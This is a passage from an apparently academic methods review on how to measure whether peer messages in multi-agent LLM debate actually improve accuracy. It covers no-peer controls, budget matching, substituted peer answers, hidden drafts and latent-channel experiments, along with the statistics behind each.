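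Hao and colleagues gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The agents' first answers disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these had no second-round data, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent answered these questions again under three conditions. In one it saw only its own earlier answer, in another it also saw its four peers' answers, and in a third it saw the peers' reasoning as well. All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider.

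| Condition | Answers changed | Agents right | Majority right | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Asked again alone | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| With peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| With peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The first two columns of figures cover the 5,200 pairs, and the last two cover all 4,900 questions. Without the control, debate would seem to have raised individual accuracy by 9 points. Asking again accounts for 5.3 of those points, and the peers' answers and reasoning account for the other 3.7.

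The group's majority answer was no more accurate after full-reasoning debate than after asking the agents again alone, and debate used 57% more tokens. Each method was right on 107 questions that the other got wrong. The 95% interval for the difference in majority accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points. It is this narrow because both methods were compared on the same questions, whereas two separate sets of 4,900 questions would have given about ±1.7 points. But the agents answered again on only about a fifth of the questions, so debate could still have improved accuracy on those by up to 2.8 points.

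More correct answers don't always produce more correct majorities, because the size of a majority doesn't affect the result of a vote. If peers raise the number of correct agents from three to five on one question and lower it from three to two on another, the total number of correct answers rises by one, but the group may lose its correct majority on the second question.

Hao and colleagues also classified individual changes. In the control, 1,923 pairs changed their answers without peer information. Of the 3,277 that did not, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer when they saw the peers' answers, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. The interval clustered by question is 27.5–31.2%, compared with 27.7–30.9% if all pairs are treated as independent. Another 487 pairs kept their answers in both conditions but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning.

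Of the 960 adoptions, 349 were corrections, 295 were corruptions and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Many receivers had little chance of a correction, since 49% of those that began wrong and kept their answer in the control had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared receivers that had an opportunity to change for better or worse, and adjusted for how many peers shared their first answer. After seeing the peers' answers, about 33% of the receivers that began wrong adopted a right answer, and 24% of those that began right adopted a wrong one. This gap doesn't prove that the receivers recognized good answers, because question difficulty could also produce it. The researchers avoided this problem in a separate experiment by constructing the peers' answers themselves.

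### How wording and model change the baseline

GPT-4o's 37% rate depends partly on the wording of the prompt. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, the model changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider" it. The paired difference was 7.9 points, with an interval of 4.4 to 11.6. A study that used the first wording for its control and the second for its debate would mistake this difference for an effect of the peers.

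The no-peer change rate varies even more between models. On MMLU-Pro, it was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Part of this gap may come from the different sets of questions, since each model answered again only the questions on which its own copies had disagreed (141 for DeepSeek and 337 for Qwen).

Seeing its peers' answers also made Qwen3-Plus change its own less often, 48% of the time compared with 74% in the control, where it could not see them. A debate log would include only the 48%, which could be mistaken for strong peer pressure to change.

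Agents can also converge without peers. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of AI judges assessed 280 candidate answers, and 43.2% of their initial verdicts were unanimous. That share rose to 83.6% when the judges reconsidered without any contact with each other, compared with about 94% when they debated. Reconsidering alone therefore reproduced about four-fifths of the rise seen with debate.

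### Why one stable answer proves little

A receiver that keeps its answer in one no-peer call might change it in the next. Let q be a receiver's chance of changing when asked again alone, and q̄ the average over all receivers. Among those that stayed put once, the expected share that would change in a second identical call is

q̄ − Var(q) / (1 − q̄).

With q̄ = 0.37, this share could be anywhere from 0%, if some receivers always change and the rest never do, to 37%, if every receiver has the same chance of changing. As in the cube example, some of these redraws would match a peer's answer by chance, and the 29.3% may include such cases.

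In the published counts, 2,436 pairs changed when the peers' answers were visible, and 1,342 of those also changed in the control. The other 1,094 changed only with the peers' answers visible, while 581 pairs changed only in the control. If the peers' answers made no difference, those last two numbers should be about equal. They differ by 513 pairs, little more than half of the 960 that count as strict conformity.

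The excess could also understate the influence of peers, since some of the 581 may have kept their answers because a peer agreed with them. Hao and colleagues point out that influence can also be missed because receivers that changed once in the control cannot count as conformists, even if peers would have swayed them. A second no-peer call for every receiver would show how many that were stable in the first call switch to a peer's answer in the second, and that share could be subtracted from the 29.3%. The average accuracies in the table don't have this problem, because they don't require classifying individual receivers.

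### Reasoning about unrelated problems

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with self-correction and, to check the effect of extra text, with the unrelated reasoning mentioned earlier. Ten copies of one model answered in three rounds, and each debater read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. The benchmarks were GSM-Hard, which puts unusually large numbers into school mathematics problems, and a set of difficult subjects from MMLU. The group accuracies after the third round were:

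| Benchmark | Model | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
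| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, and debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Both debate and self-correction more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer.

On GSM-Hard, Ministral's accuracy was 17 points lower with unrelated reasoning than with self-correction, and another 10.6 points lower in real debate. Most of the loss therefore came from adding other agents' text, whether or not it was relevant. Qwen's accuracy rose slightly with unrelated reasoning and was lower with relevant reasoning than with unrelated reasoning. Separating the effect of debate into these two steps is more informative than the entropy identity described earlier because each step compares conditions that differ mainly in the text shown to the receiver. However, the lengths also differed, with Qwen using 18,240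 tokens per problem in debate and 13,410 with unrelated reasoning.

Five of the six rows use only 100 questions, each run three times. Three runs of one question are not independent, and some of the published p-values are too small even if we treat them as independent. For Ministral on MMLU-Hard, self-correction was right in 10 more of the 300 runs than debate was. The paper reports p = 0.002, but with a net difference of 10 its test cannot give a value below 0.004. Ministral's loss of nearly 28 points on GSM-Hard is far too large for these problems to matter, but the gaps of 2 to 6 points on the small samples are less certain. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, Qwen scored slightly higher on MMLU-Hard with debate (61.7%) than with self-correction (60.0%), but the difference was not significant.

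An equal limit on response length can also put debate at a disadvantage. With a limit of 350 tokens, 82% of Ministral's third-round debate responses on MMLU-Hard were unreadable, compared with 30% in self-correction. Debate was 26.3 points less accurate. At 1,024 tokens, all responses were readable and the gap shrank to 3.3 points.

### Calls, tokens and context length

Researchers can match the two sides of a comparison on the number of calls, the number of tokens or the length of context (the text the receiver reads before it answers). Each control rules out a different alternative explanation.

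*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debates among three agents over three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks. The advantage disappeared when the comparison was a majority vote over nine independent answers, which uses the same number of calls as the debate.

Matching tokens shows whether the same budget would do more good if it paid for independent answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many answers that budget buys. If K agents debate for T rounds and read their peers' latest messages in each round after the first, the debate costs as much as

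KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Five agents and three rounds make 15 calls but cost as much as 15 + 40r answers. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. It was right on 56.7% of 250 MMLU-Pro questions. The estimated accuracy of voting at the same cost was 58.1%, and the interval for the difference ran from −6.5 to +3.5 points.

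Matching context length tests whether the receiver changed its answer merely because its prompt was longer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested six models and found that a plain request to answer again led to harmful revisions in 10.3% of cases. When the request was matched in length to the peer messages, the rate rose to 19.7%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced peer messages with text about other questions, cut or repeated to the same number of characters. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with real debate. A vote over 22 answers would not have tested the effect of prompt length, because each answer comes from a short prompt.

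The control and the debate do not always need equal budgets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a control with the same or fewer resources is enough to rule out a benefit from interaction, but showing a benefit requires a control with at least as many. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the re-asked agents matched the debaters' majority accuracy with fewer tokens, so the debate's larger budget cannot explain the lack of a benefit.

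*PACE* also reviews nine published studies. Of 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over a baseline that drew several answers. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of debate, so the share may differ in the wider literature. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which gives debate and voting the same maximum budget, found a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

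Some models write long private reasoning before they answer, and researchers can match this part of the budget on its own. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent system the same maximum number of these thinking tokens. The questions required combining several facts. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, the results for the single agent and for debate were:

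| Maximum thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate was ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The limit counted thinking tokens but not prompts, so the debaters could read their peers' messages without using any of it. Systems with the same limit also used different amounts. With a limit of 1,000, a single Gemini-2.5-Flash agent averaged fewer than 300 thinking tokens, while a team that worked in sequence used about twice as many. By the rule in *PACE*, this imbalance makes the single agent's good results more convincing and any win for the multi-agent systems less so.

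The only consistent win was debate's with Gemini-2.5-Pro on MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, where it beat the single agent by 3.0 to 5.1 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. When Tran and Kiela encouraged the single agent to think for longer, debate's lead shrank to at most 3.0 points, and at 2,000 tokens it disappeared. More thinking could therefore account for part of debate's advantage.

### Comparisons that interaction wins

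The clearest evidence in favour of peer messages comes from Li, Liu and Yuen. In a follow-up experiment, they started debate and private revision from the same saved first answers. Both conditions used the debate prompt, but in private revision each agent saw only its own previous response. Debate was more accurate by 1.4 to 4.8 points in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, each tested on 2,000 questions. *The Cost of Consensus* made nearly the same comparison and found the opposite. Li, Liu and Yuen used panels of three agents instead of ten, and some of their models were newer, such as Qwen3-8B. Either difference might explain the disagreement. Two caveats are that they planned the follow-up after their main study and that the debaters had more text to process than the agents that revised privately.

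Interaction has also helped on long tasks. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) compared communicating and independent agents on 25 games, giving each agent the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same resources. Communication helped on 18 games and hurt on 7. The largest gain was 4.3 levels, and no loss exceeded 0.85 levels. In one game, all 64 single-agent attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts.

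The team's advantage depended on the budget here too. Up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the best of several independent agents did better than a team. A team of five agents, each with only a fifth of the normal number of actions, did worse than a single agent with the full number. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) also reports that the advantage of teams grows with the budget. Several small teams, whose members shared their work on a forum, beat both one big team and the best of many agents working alone. The study had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, and the method needs a reliable way to pick the best team's result.

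On these tasks, agents can share discoveries that the others have not made. Communication can help even more when agents have to coordinate their actions. In *MECoBench* (2026), pairs of agents carried out tasks in simulated physical environments, with or without communication. On tasks they could do in parallel, communication raised the success rate from 71.9% to 83.3% for Gemma4-31B and from 58.3% to 80.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On sequential tasks, which can require one agent to hand something to the other, the rate rose from 17.7% to 82.3% for Gemma4-31B and from 7.3% to 36.5% for the Qwen3 model.

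The evidence is less direct for teams that mix different models. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a team of two different models trained specifically for debate gained 5.0 points on average after debating. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ten mixed teams improved from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and hardly at all after that. Both figures compare answers before and after an exchange, so they include the effect of a second attempt. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* names diversity and the agents' own reasoning ability as the two main drivers of success, but it compares different teams rather than the same team with and without messages.

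A win over independent answers does not always mean that the agents used one another's information, as another experiment in *PACE* shows. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the criteria was right 92.5% of the time. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 independent answers, which used nearly the same number of tokens. Agents that instead read messages about other cases were right 24.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Those irrelevant messages made agents more likely to abandon the wrong candidate, whereas peers in real debate usually supported it. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6% of cases.

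## Replacing a peer's answer with a chosen one

In peer-answer substitution, the researcher chooses the peers' answers and then reruns the receiver. This can separate the effect of a right peer answer from that of a wrong one. The no-peer control cannot, because it measures the effect of whatever the peers happened to write, and peers tend to be right on questions that the receiver also finds easy.

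Solomon Asch used the same idea with people in the 1950s. He asked members of small groups to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each group had only one real participant. The rest were confederates who followed a script and all gave the same wrong answer on certain rounds. People who judged the lines alone rarely made mistakes, but many of the participants in groups went along with the confederates at least once. Because the script fixed the confederates' answers in advance, neither the difficulty of a comparison nor the participant's own judgement could have affected those answers. The script also made the situation artificial, since a whole group would hardly ever misjudge such obviously different lines without instructions. Substitution experiments with AI agents have the same strength and weakness.

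### From a frozen question to an average effect

The experiment has six steps:

1. Let the receiver answer alone, and freeze the question, the options and this first answer.
2. Build a pool of peer messages for the question, sorted by the answer they give.
3. Draw a message from the pool at random.
4. Insert it in the receiver's prompt, keeping the format, position and length the same for every kind of message.
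5. Run the receiver several times with each message, in separate calls.
6. Calculate the difference between conditions for each case, then average over cases.

The safest source of replacement answers is the model itself. If a researcher puts the question to fifty copies, any wrong answers they give are ones a real peer could have given. An invented answer may be one that no copy would ever choose, in which case the receiver would never face it in a real debate.

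Small details of the prompt can matter here, as they did for the no-peer control. Hao and colleagues found that 29.2% of the receivers that were stable without peers adopted a peer's answer on GPQA-Diamond. The share was 27.2% when they shuffled the order of the peers' answers and 25.6% when they reworded the prompt.

For two kinds of message, a and b, the estimand is E[Y(a) − Y(b)], where Y(a) is the receiver's outcome after a message drawn at random from those in the pool that give answer a. With n cases and R reruns per condition, the estimate is

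(1/n) Σ [Ȳᵢ(a) − Ȳᵢ(b)],

where Ȳᵢ(a) is the share of right answers among the reruns of case i with message a. If each case comes from a different question, the standard error is

√{[V + (vₐ + v_b)/R] / n}.

Here V is the variance of the true effect between cases, and vₐ and v_b are the variances of a single rerun after messages a and b. Suppose that a typical receiver is right 80% of the time after message a and 45% after message b, and that V is 0.04. With 250 cases and one rerun each, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. Five reruns each reduce it to 2.2 points. Using the same number of calls for 1,250 cases with one rerun each would reduce it to 1.9 points, so adding cases helps slightly more than adding reruns if the benchmark has enough cases.

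If a coin flip decides whether the inserted answer is right or wrong, the question's difficulty no longer affects which kind the receiver gets. In the earlier example of agents that ignore their peers, the logged agents were right 75% of the time when the peer was right and 37.5% when it was wrong, which made right peers look helpful. With random assignment, both groups contain the same mix of easy and hard questions, and the agents are right 60% of the time in each. The text of the message still depends on the question, since the right answer to one question is wrong for another.

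Researchers can also give every receiver every kind of message in separate calls, so that all conditions contain exactly the same questions.

### Zero to three right peers

Hao and colleagues used this second design to test how the number of correct peers affects a receiver whose own answer is wrong. They began with GPT-4o agents that had answered an MMLU-Pro question incorrectly and repeated their answer when asked again alone. This gave 1,680 agent-question pairs across 689 questions. Before looking at any outcomes, they used a fixed random seed to pick one agent per question and then 250 of the questions.

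Each receiver answered in four separate calls. It always saw its own first answer and the answers of four peers, without reasoning. In the table, C is the right answer, and W2 and W3 are two wrong answers that differ from the receiver's own:

| Peers' answers | Right peers | Receivers right | Change from the row above (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2, W2, W2, W3 | 0 | 5.6% | – |
| W2, W2, W2, C | 1 | 14.0% | +8.4 points (5.2 to 12.0) |
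| Two right, two wrong | 2 | 61.2% | +47.2 points (41.2 to 53.2) |
| Three right, one wrong | 3 | 89.2% | +28.0 points (22.4 to 33.6) |

They also varied the positions of the peers' answers evenly and mixed the order of the calls, so that neither could favour one condition.

The first step is the easiest to interpret because it replaces a single answer and leaves the three-to-one majority for W2 in place. The 8.4 points are therefore the effect of one peer switching from a wrong answer to the right one. The later steps also change the size of the majority. Going from one right peer to two adds a supporter for the right answer and also removes the wrong answer's majority, so we can't determine from the experiment which change produced most of the 47-point rise.

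A receiver that always adopted the most common answer would be right 0%, 0%, about 50% and 100% of the time in the four conditions. The results are within 14 points of these figures in every condition. With two right peers, receivers gave the right answer 61.2% of the time. The paper's label "balanced" suggests that the two wrong peers agreed with each other. If they did, the right and wrong answers had equal support, and the result is modest evidence that receivers also used their own knowledge of the question.

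Fourteen of the 250 receivers gave the right answer even though no peer had suggested it, so a receiver that kept its answer once in the no-peer control could still change it. All 250 receivers started with a wrong answer, so the experiment could show changes from wrong to right but not from right to wrong.

### Weighting the conditions by how often they occur

The four conditions were equally common in the experiment. In ordinary debate, a receiver that is wrong usually has few right peers, because it is often facing a hard question. Let w(k) be the share of receivers that have k right peers in ordinary debate. The expected accuracy there is

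Σ w(k) E[Y(k) | K = k],

where K is the number of right peers that a receiver really had.

The following calculation is only an illustration. Among all 1,811 receivers that began wrong and were stable without peers, 891 had no right peer and 205 had a majority of right peers. The remaining 715 had one or two, and Hao and colleagues do not give the exact split. However, their other results show that 270 of the 715 had three peers who shared the receiver's wrong answer, which leaves exactly one right peer. If we apply the experimental accuracies to these shares, we get:

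| Right peers in ordinary debate | Share of receivers | Accuracy in the experiment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 5.6% | 2.8 points |
| One or two | 39.5% | 14.0% or 61.2% | 5.5 to 17.1 points |
| Three or four | 11.3% | 89.2% (with three) | 10.1 points |
| All | 100% | | 18.4% to 30.0% |

A simple average of the four conditions would have given 42.5%, far above this range.

We can compare the range with the results when the same 1,811 receivers saw their real peers' answers. At least 349 of them (19.3%) gave the right answer after adopting it from a peer. Up to 143 more may have reached it without a peer suggesting it, so the total share who gave the right answer is between 19.3% and 27.2%. The weighted estimate is consistent with this, although both ranges are wide.

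The calculation uses the effect of k right peers averaged over all receivers in the experiment, but the formula requires the effect on receivers that really had k right peers. This substitution could fail elsewhere. Receivers with no right peers probably faced harder questions than the rest, so the 5.6% may be too high for them. With enough cases, a researcher could group receivers by how many right peers they originally had and take the effect of k right peers from the group that had k. The experiment also used one receiver per question, whereas in ordinary debate a question that four agents got wrong contributes four receivers.

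Besides the number of right peers, the first two conditions also differ from real debates because no peer shared the receiver's first answer. Among the 920 real receivers with at least one right peer, 742 also had a peer that shared their wrong answer. Of the receivers with no such supporter, 60.1% adopted the right answer, compared with 18.9% of those with three. Question difficulty may explain part of this difference, so a better experiment would vary support for the receiver's own answer separately.

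Weighting can also make two groups comparable. In the original debates, 37.9% of receivers that were wrong and had a right peer adopted the right answer, while 20.1% of those that were right adopted a wrong one. Receivers that were right tended to have more supporters, which made them less likely to change. Weighting the groups to have the same distribution of supporters gives the rates reported earlier, about 33% and 24%, and removes about half of the gap.

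### Cases that are easy to sway

A separate experiment by Hao and colleagues shows how much the choice of cases can affect the results. To study harmful influence, they selected 500 agent-question cases from questions on which debate had apparently changed GPT-4o's answer from right to wrong. The prompt presented the right answer as GPT-4o's own earlier answer and added one peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases.

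They also tested GPT-4o on 14,055 cases selected only because it and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly. In this test, three anonymous peers gave the same wrong answer and one gave the right answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in only 4.05% of cases, even though three peers now supported that answer instead of one. The selection of cases probably explains most of the contrast with the earlier test, though the correct peer and differences in the prompts may explain part of it.

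In 247 of the 500 selected cases, GPT-4o had not given the right answer that the prompt attributed to it. In 193 of these, almost two-fifths of the sample, its real first answer was the same wrong answer that the peer then gave, so a receiver that "adopted" the peer's answer was returning to its own earlier answer.

Comparisons between conditions can still be fair in such a sample. In a second version of the experiment, 8.2% of receivers chose the wrong answer when asked again without seeing it, and 63.6% chose it after a peer gave it. The 55-point difference is an effect of the peer's answer in these cases. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't measure how often a wrong peer misleads GPT-4o in ordinary debate.

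Substitution also lets researchers give identical peer answers to different models. Ordinary debate does not, because the peers are copies of the model being tested and their mistakes differ from one model to another. In the larger test, Qwen3-Plus abandoned its right answer in 2.9% of the 14,055 cases, compared with 5.1% for GPT-4o. Some of those changes would probably have occurred without peers, so the gap may partly reflect how stable each model's answers are.

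### Showing or hiding a draft

A researcher can also keep the peers' real messages and vary only whether the receiver sees them. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of agents in which one drafts an answer and the other, the receiver, gives the final one. The receiver saw either the draft or a neutral placeholder in the same position in the prompt. In the main comparison, the receiver also had the evidence it needed, such as relevant passages or a description of a database. The experiment covered 25 combinations of five receivers and five benchmarks.

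Across all combinations, showing the receiver the draft changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (interval −4.1 to +3.3). This average combines large effects in both directions. The paper counts a question as solvable if the receiver was right in at least two of three runs with the evidence but without the draft. On these questions, the draft turned 297 of 2,667 right answers wrong (11.1%, and as many as 32% in one combination). Without DROP, a benchmark for which the transitions are less detailed, the draft turned 274 of 2,184 right answers wrong and 202 of 966 wrong answers right.

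Chance alone would produce some changes in each direction, as with the transition tables discussed earlier. Gong and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same number of calls but no draft. On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, GPT-4o-mini went from right to wrong 17 times with the draft and twice without it. For a DeepSeek model, the counts were nine and zero. Random variation between calls can therefore explain only a small part of the harm.

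They also checked 82 of the answers that had become wrong and found that 77 (94%) matched the wrong answer in the draft. They compare this with a chance rate of about 20%, which assumes five plausible wrong answers per question. The true chance rate is probably higher, since models often make the same mistakes. A stricter baseline would be how often the receiver's wrong answers match the draft's when the receiver has not seen the draft. Still, the chance rate would have to be very high to explain 77 matches out of 82.

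Whether a developer should hide the drafts depends on how often they are wrong. For GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, hiding a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, and hiding a right one lowered it by 20.7. Since 61.3% of the drafts were wrong, the overall effect was

0.613 × 10.9 − 0.387 × 20.7 = −1.3 points.

On a benchmark of questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia, only 13.3% of the drafts were wrong, and hiding all the drafts lowered the score by 21.8 points. An experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong drafts would have missed this difference between the two tasks.

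### Different messages with the same label

Right and wrong drafts arise on different questions, so comparisons of their effects are confounded by question difficulty. Gong and colleagues avoided this by rewriting drafts to reach the opposite conclusion on the same question. They kept the references to the evidence and the step-by-step format, and the new versions shared 60–73% of their tokens with the originals. In all eleven combinations of receiver and benchmark they tested, accuracy fell when they made a right conclusion wrong and rose when they made a wrong one right. On the Wikipedia questions, it fell by 72 points and rose by 46, though the rise was measured on only 16 wrong drafts.

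The rewritten drafts contain different reasoning as well as a different conclusion. In another version, Gong and colleagues changed only the final answer and the sentence stating the conclusion. This isolates the answer, but the message's conclusion then contradicts its reasoning. The effect was significant in four of nine combinations. In the other five, the answer may have had little influence, or the receiver may have noticed the contradiction and distrusted the message. A real peer would rarely contradict itself so plainly, so weak results in this test do not show that real peers' conclusions have little influence.

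Even naturally written messages can differ a great deal within one category. "A wrong message" sounds like a single treatment, but it covers everything from a bare wrong answer to a nearly complete solution with a slip in the last step. The average effect is

E[Y(wrong message)] = Σ P(v) E[Y(v)],

where v stands for the different versions and P(v) for how common each is in the pool. Two researchers with different pools can therefore measure different effects without either making a mistake.

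One result shows how much these versions can differ. When a Kimi model wrote the drafts for one set of multi-step questions, showing its wrong drafts raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.5 points. The wrong drafts lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions that the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. Sorting questions by the outcome without a message exaggerates this contrast because of regression to the mean. But a plausible cause of the gains is that wrong drafts can still contain the right answer. Among the 22 questions on which a wrong draft helped, 86% of the drafts had it somewhere in the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's drafts were about a quarter as long as Kimi's, so a pool of its wrong drafts would contain fewer such clues.

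### A message about another question

Replacing a message with a placeholder removes most of its text as well as its content, and the receiver may react to either change. A researcher can instead keep a full message in the prompt but take it from another question, as in the controls with unrelated reasoning described earlier. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, used such messages to test how much the content mattered between pairs of Qwen models. One model, the helper, wrote background knowledge without answering the question, and the receiver read it before choosing an option. For each question in a benchmark, they gave the receiver the message written for a different question, half the list away.

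Across seven combinations of model pair and benchmark, the irrelevant message changed 4.0–29.8% of the answers the receiver gave alone. In six of the seven, the receiver got more questions right with the real message than with the irrelevant one, but only by 1 to 30 questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the receiver in the smallest pair got 285 of 742 questions right alone and 346 with the real message. Because the difference between the two messages was at most 30 questions, it must have got at least 316 right with the irrelevant one, so at least half of the apparent benefit required no information about the question. On ARC-Challenge, another science benchmark, the same receiver got 110 right alone, 126 with the real message and 130 with the irrelevant one.

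Irrelevant messages can also make communication look useful in a common thought experiment. It uses an oracle that sees the receiver's answers with and without messages and always picks a right one if there is one. Any input that changes answers gives the oracle another chance, just as a redraw would. So even if the oracle does much better than the receiver alone, this doesn't show that the messages add information, as researchers sometimes conclude.

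For comparison, Li and colleagues used irrelevant messages and questions with their options reordered. They resampled the answers to these inputs until the answers differed from the receiver's original ones as often as those given with real messages did. Across the seven combinations, the oracle's gain from the comparison inputs was a median of 76% of its gain from real messages. A large oracle gain is therefore weak evidence of useful content. However, the result doesn't show that content accounts for only the remaining 24%, because the real messages and the comparison inputs changed the answers to different questions.

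### Messages made of hidden states

Some systems pass internal numbers from one model to another instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studies one in which the sender passes on its key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores as it reads and writes. People cannot tell whether such a message contains anything useful by reading it, but they can replace it and see what changes.

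Zhang and Emu gave the receiver either no message, the sender's message for the current question, its message for another question, or a message that the receiver had produced itself for the current question using the same amount of computation. They averaged the results of four different other-question messages, so that one unusual substitute could not dominate. If U stands for accuracy, then

U(current) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(current) − U(other)].

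The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message of this kind at all, and the second is the effect of content specific to the question. This is an exact identity, like the entropy decomposition discussed earlier, but here both brackets compare conditions that differ only in the message the researchers inserted. In percentage points, the results were:

| Benchmark | Model | Total effect | Any message | Specific content |
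|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For the smaller model on GSM8K, receiving any message lowered accuracy, while the message's specific content raised it. Both effects differ significantly from zero, but they nearly cancel, leaving a total effect near zero. On MATH-500, a message about another problem was enough to produce more than half of each model's gain. The study does not establish why, but one possible explanation is the limit of 2,048 tokens per response. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so a message that made the receiver finish sooner could raise accuracy without providing any information about the problem.

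Replacing the sender's message with one the receiver generated itself tests whether the receiver needed another agent. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 2 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, although the interval includes zero. The specific content helped in this case, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent. On MATH-500, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, with an interval from 2.5 to 20.

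Those 10 points do not measure the benefit of the sender's knowledge of the problem. By these figures, the receiver's own message was no better than no message and about 8 points worse than the sender's message about a different problem, so something other than relevant content must have made the sender's messages more useful. The comparison also rests on 40 problems, so 10 points are a net difference of four answers.

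Zhang and Emu recommend three checks for software errors. Two apply to any substitution experiment. The effect should disappear if the receiver cannot access the message, and replacing a message with an identical copy should change nothing.

### When a swapped message misleads

A message about another question can lower the receiver's accuracy. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained a channel between models that write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. They gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time without messages, 80.8% with the real ones and 46.8% with messages from other questions.

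The real messages therefore added 8.2 points compared with silence and 34 points compared with swapped messages. The second figure is larger because training had taught the senders to encode the answer option, and the researchers, where possible, swapped in messages from questions with a different right answer. A swapped message thus pointed the receiver to a wrong option, much like one of Asch's confederates. The 34-point difference is good evidence that the receiver used the content, but the 8.2-point gain over silence is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to add the channel.

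That figure applies only to a schedule in which the agents exchanged messages four times. When Gazzaev and colleagues allowed a single exchange just before the final answer, accuracy rose to 87.8%. In a different task, the receiver needed a specific entry from a table that only the other agent had. Repeated exchange gave 100% accuracy because the receiver could tell the other agent which entry it needed and then receive it. With one late exchange, accuracy was 10.8%, about the same as the 9.8% without messages. A whole system's performance therefore can't be predicted by multiplying the effect of one substituted message by the number of rounds.

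## Which part of a peer's message has the effect

A substituted message can change a receiver's answer through its conclusion, its reasoning, its length or the label naming its author. To find out which of these matters, researchers keep the question and the receiver's first answer fixed and edit one part of the message at a time.

### Direct and indirect effects

In the cube problem, a peer's solution consists of some algebra and a final line that gives the answer as D. The algebra can affect the receiver directly, if the receiver follows the steps and finds them convincing. It can also have an indirect effect through the stated answer, because the algebra led the peer to write D and the receiver may just copy that letter.

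Mediation analysis tries to separate the effect of a peer's reasoning from the effect of its stated answer, using records of ordinary runs. It assumes that no hidden common cause links either part of the message to the receiver's revised answer. Question difficulty, the usual confounder in debate logs, violates this assumption for both parts. Comparing repeated runs of the same question holds difficulty constant, but the reasoning and the stated answer still occur together. If the correct answer is D, for example, correct algebra nearly always ends in D, so the log has hardly any cases where correct algebra appears with a different answer or no answer.

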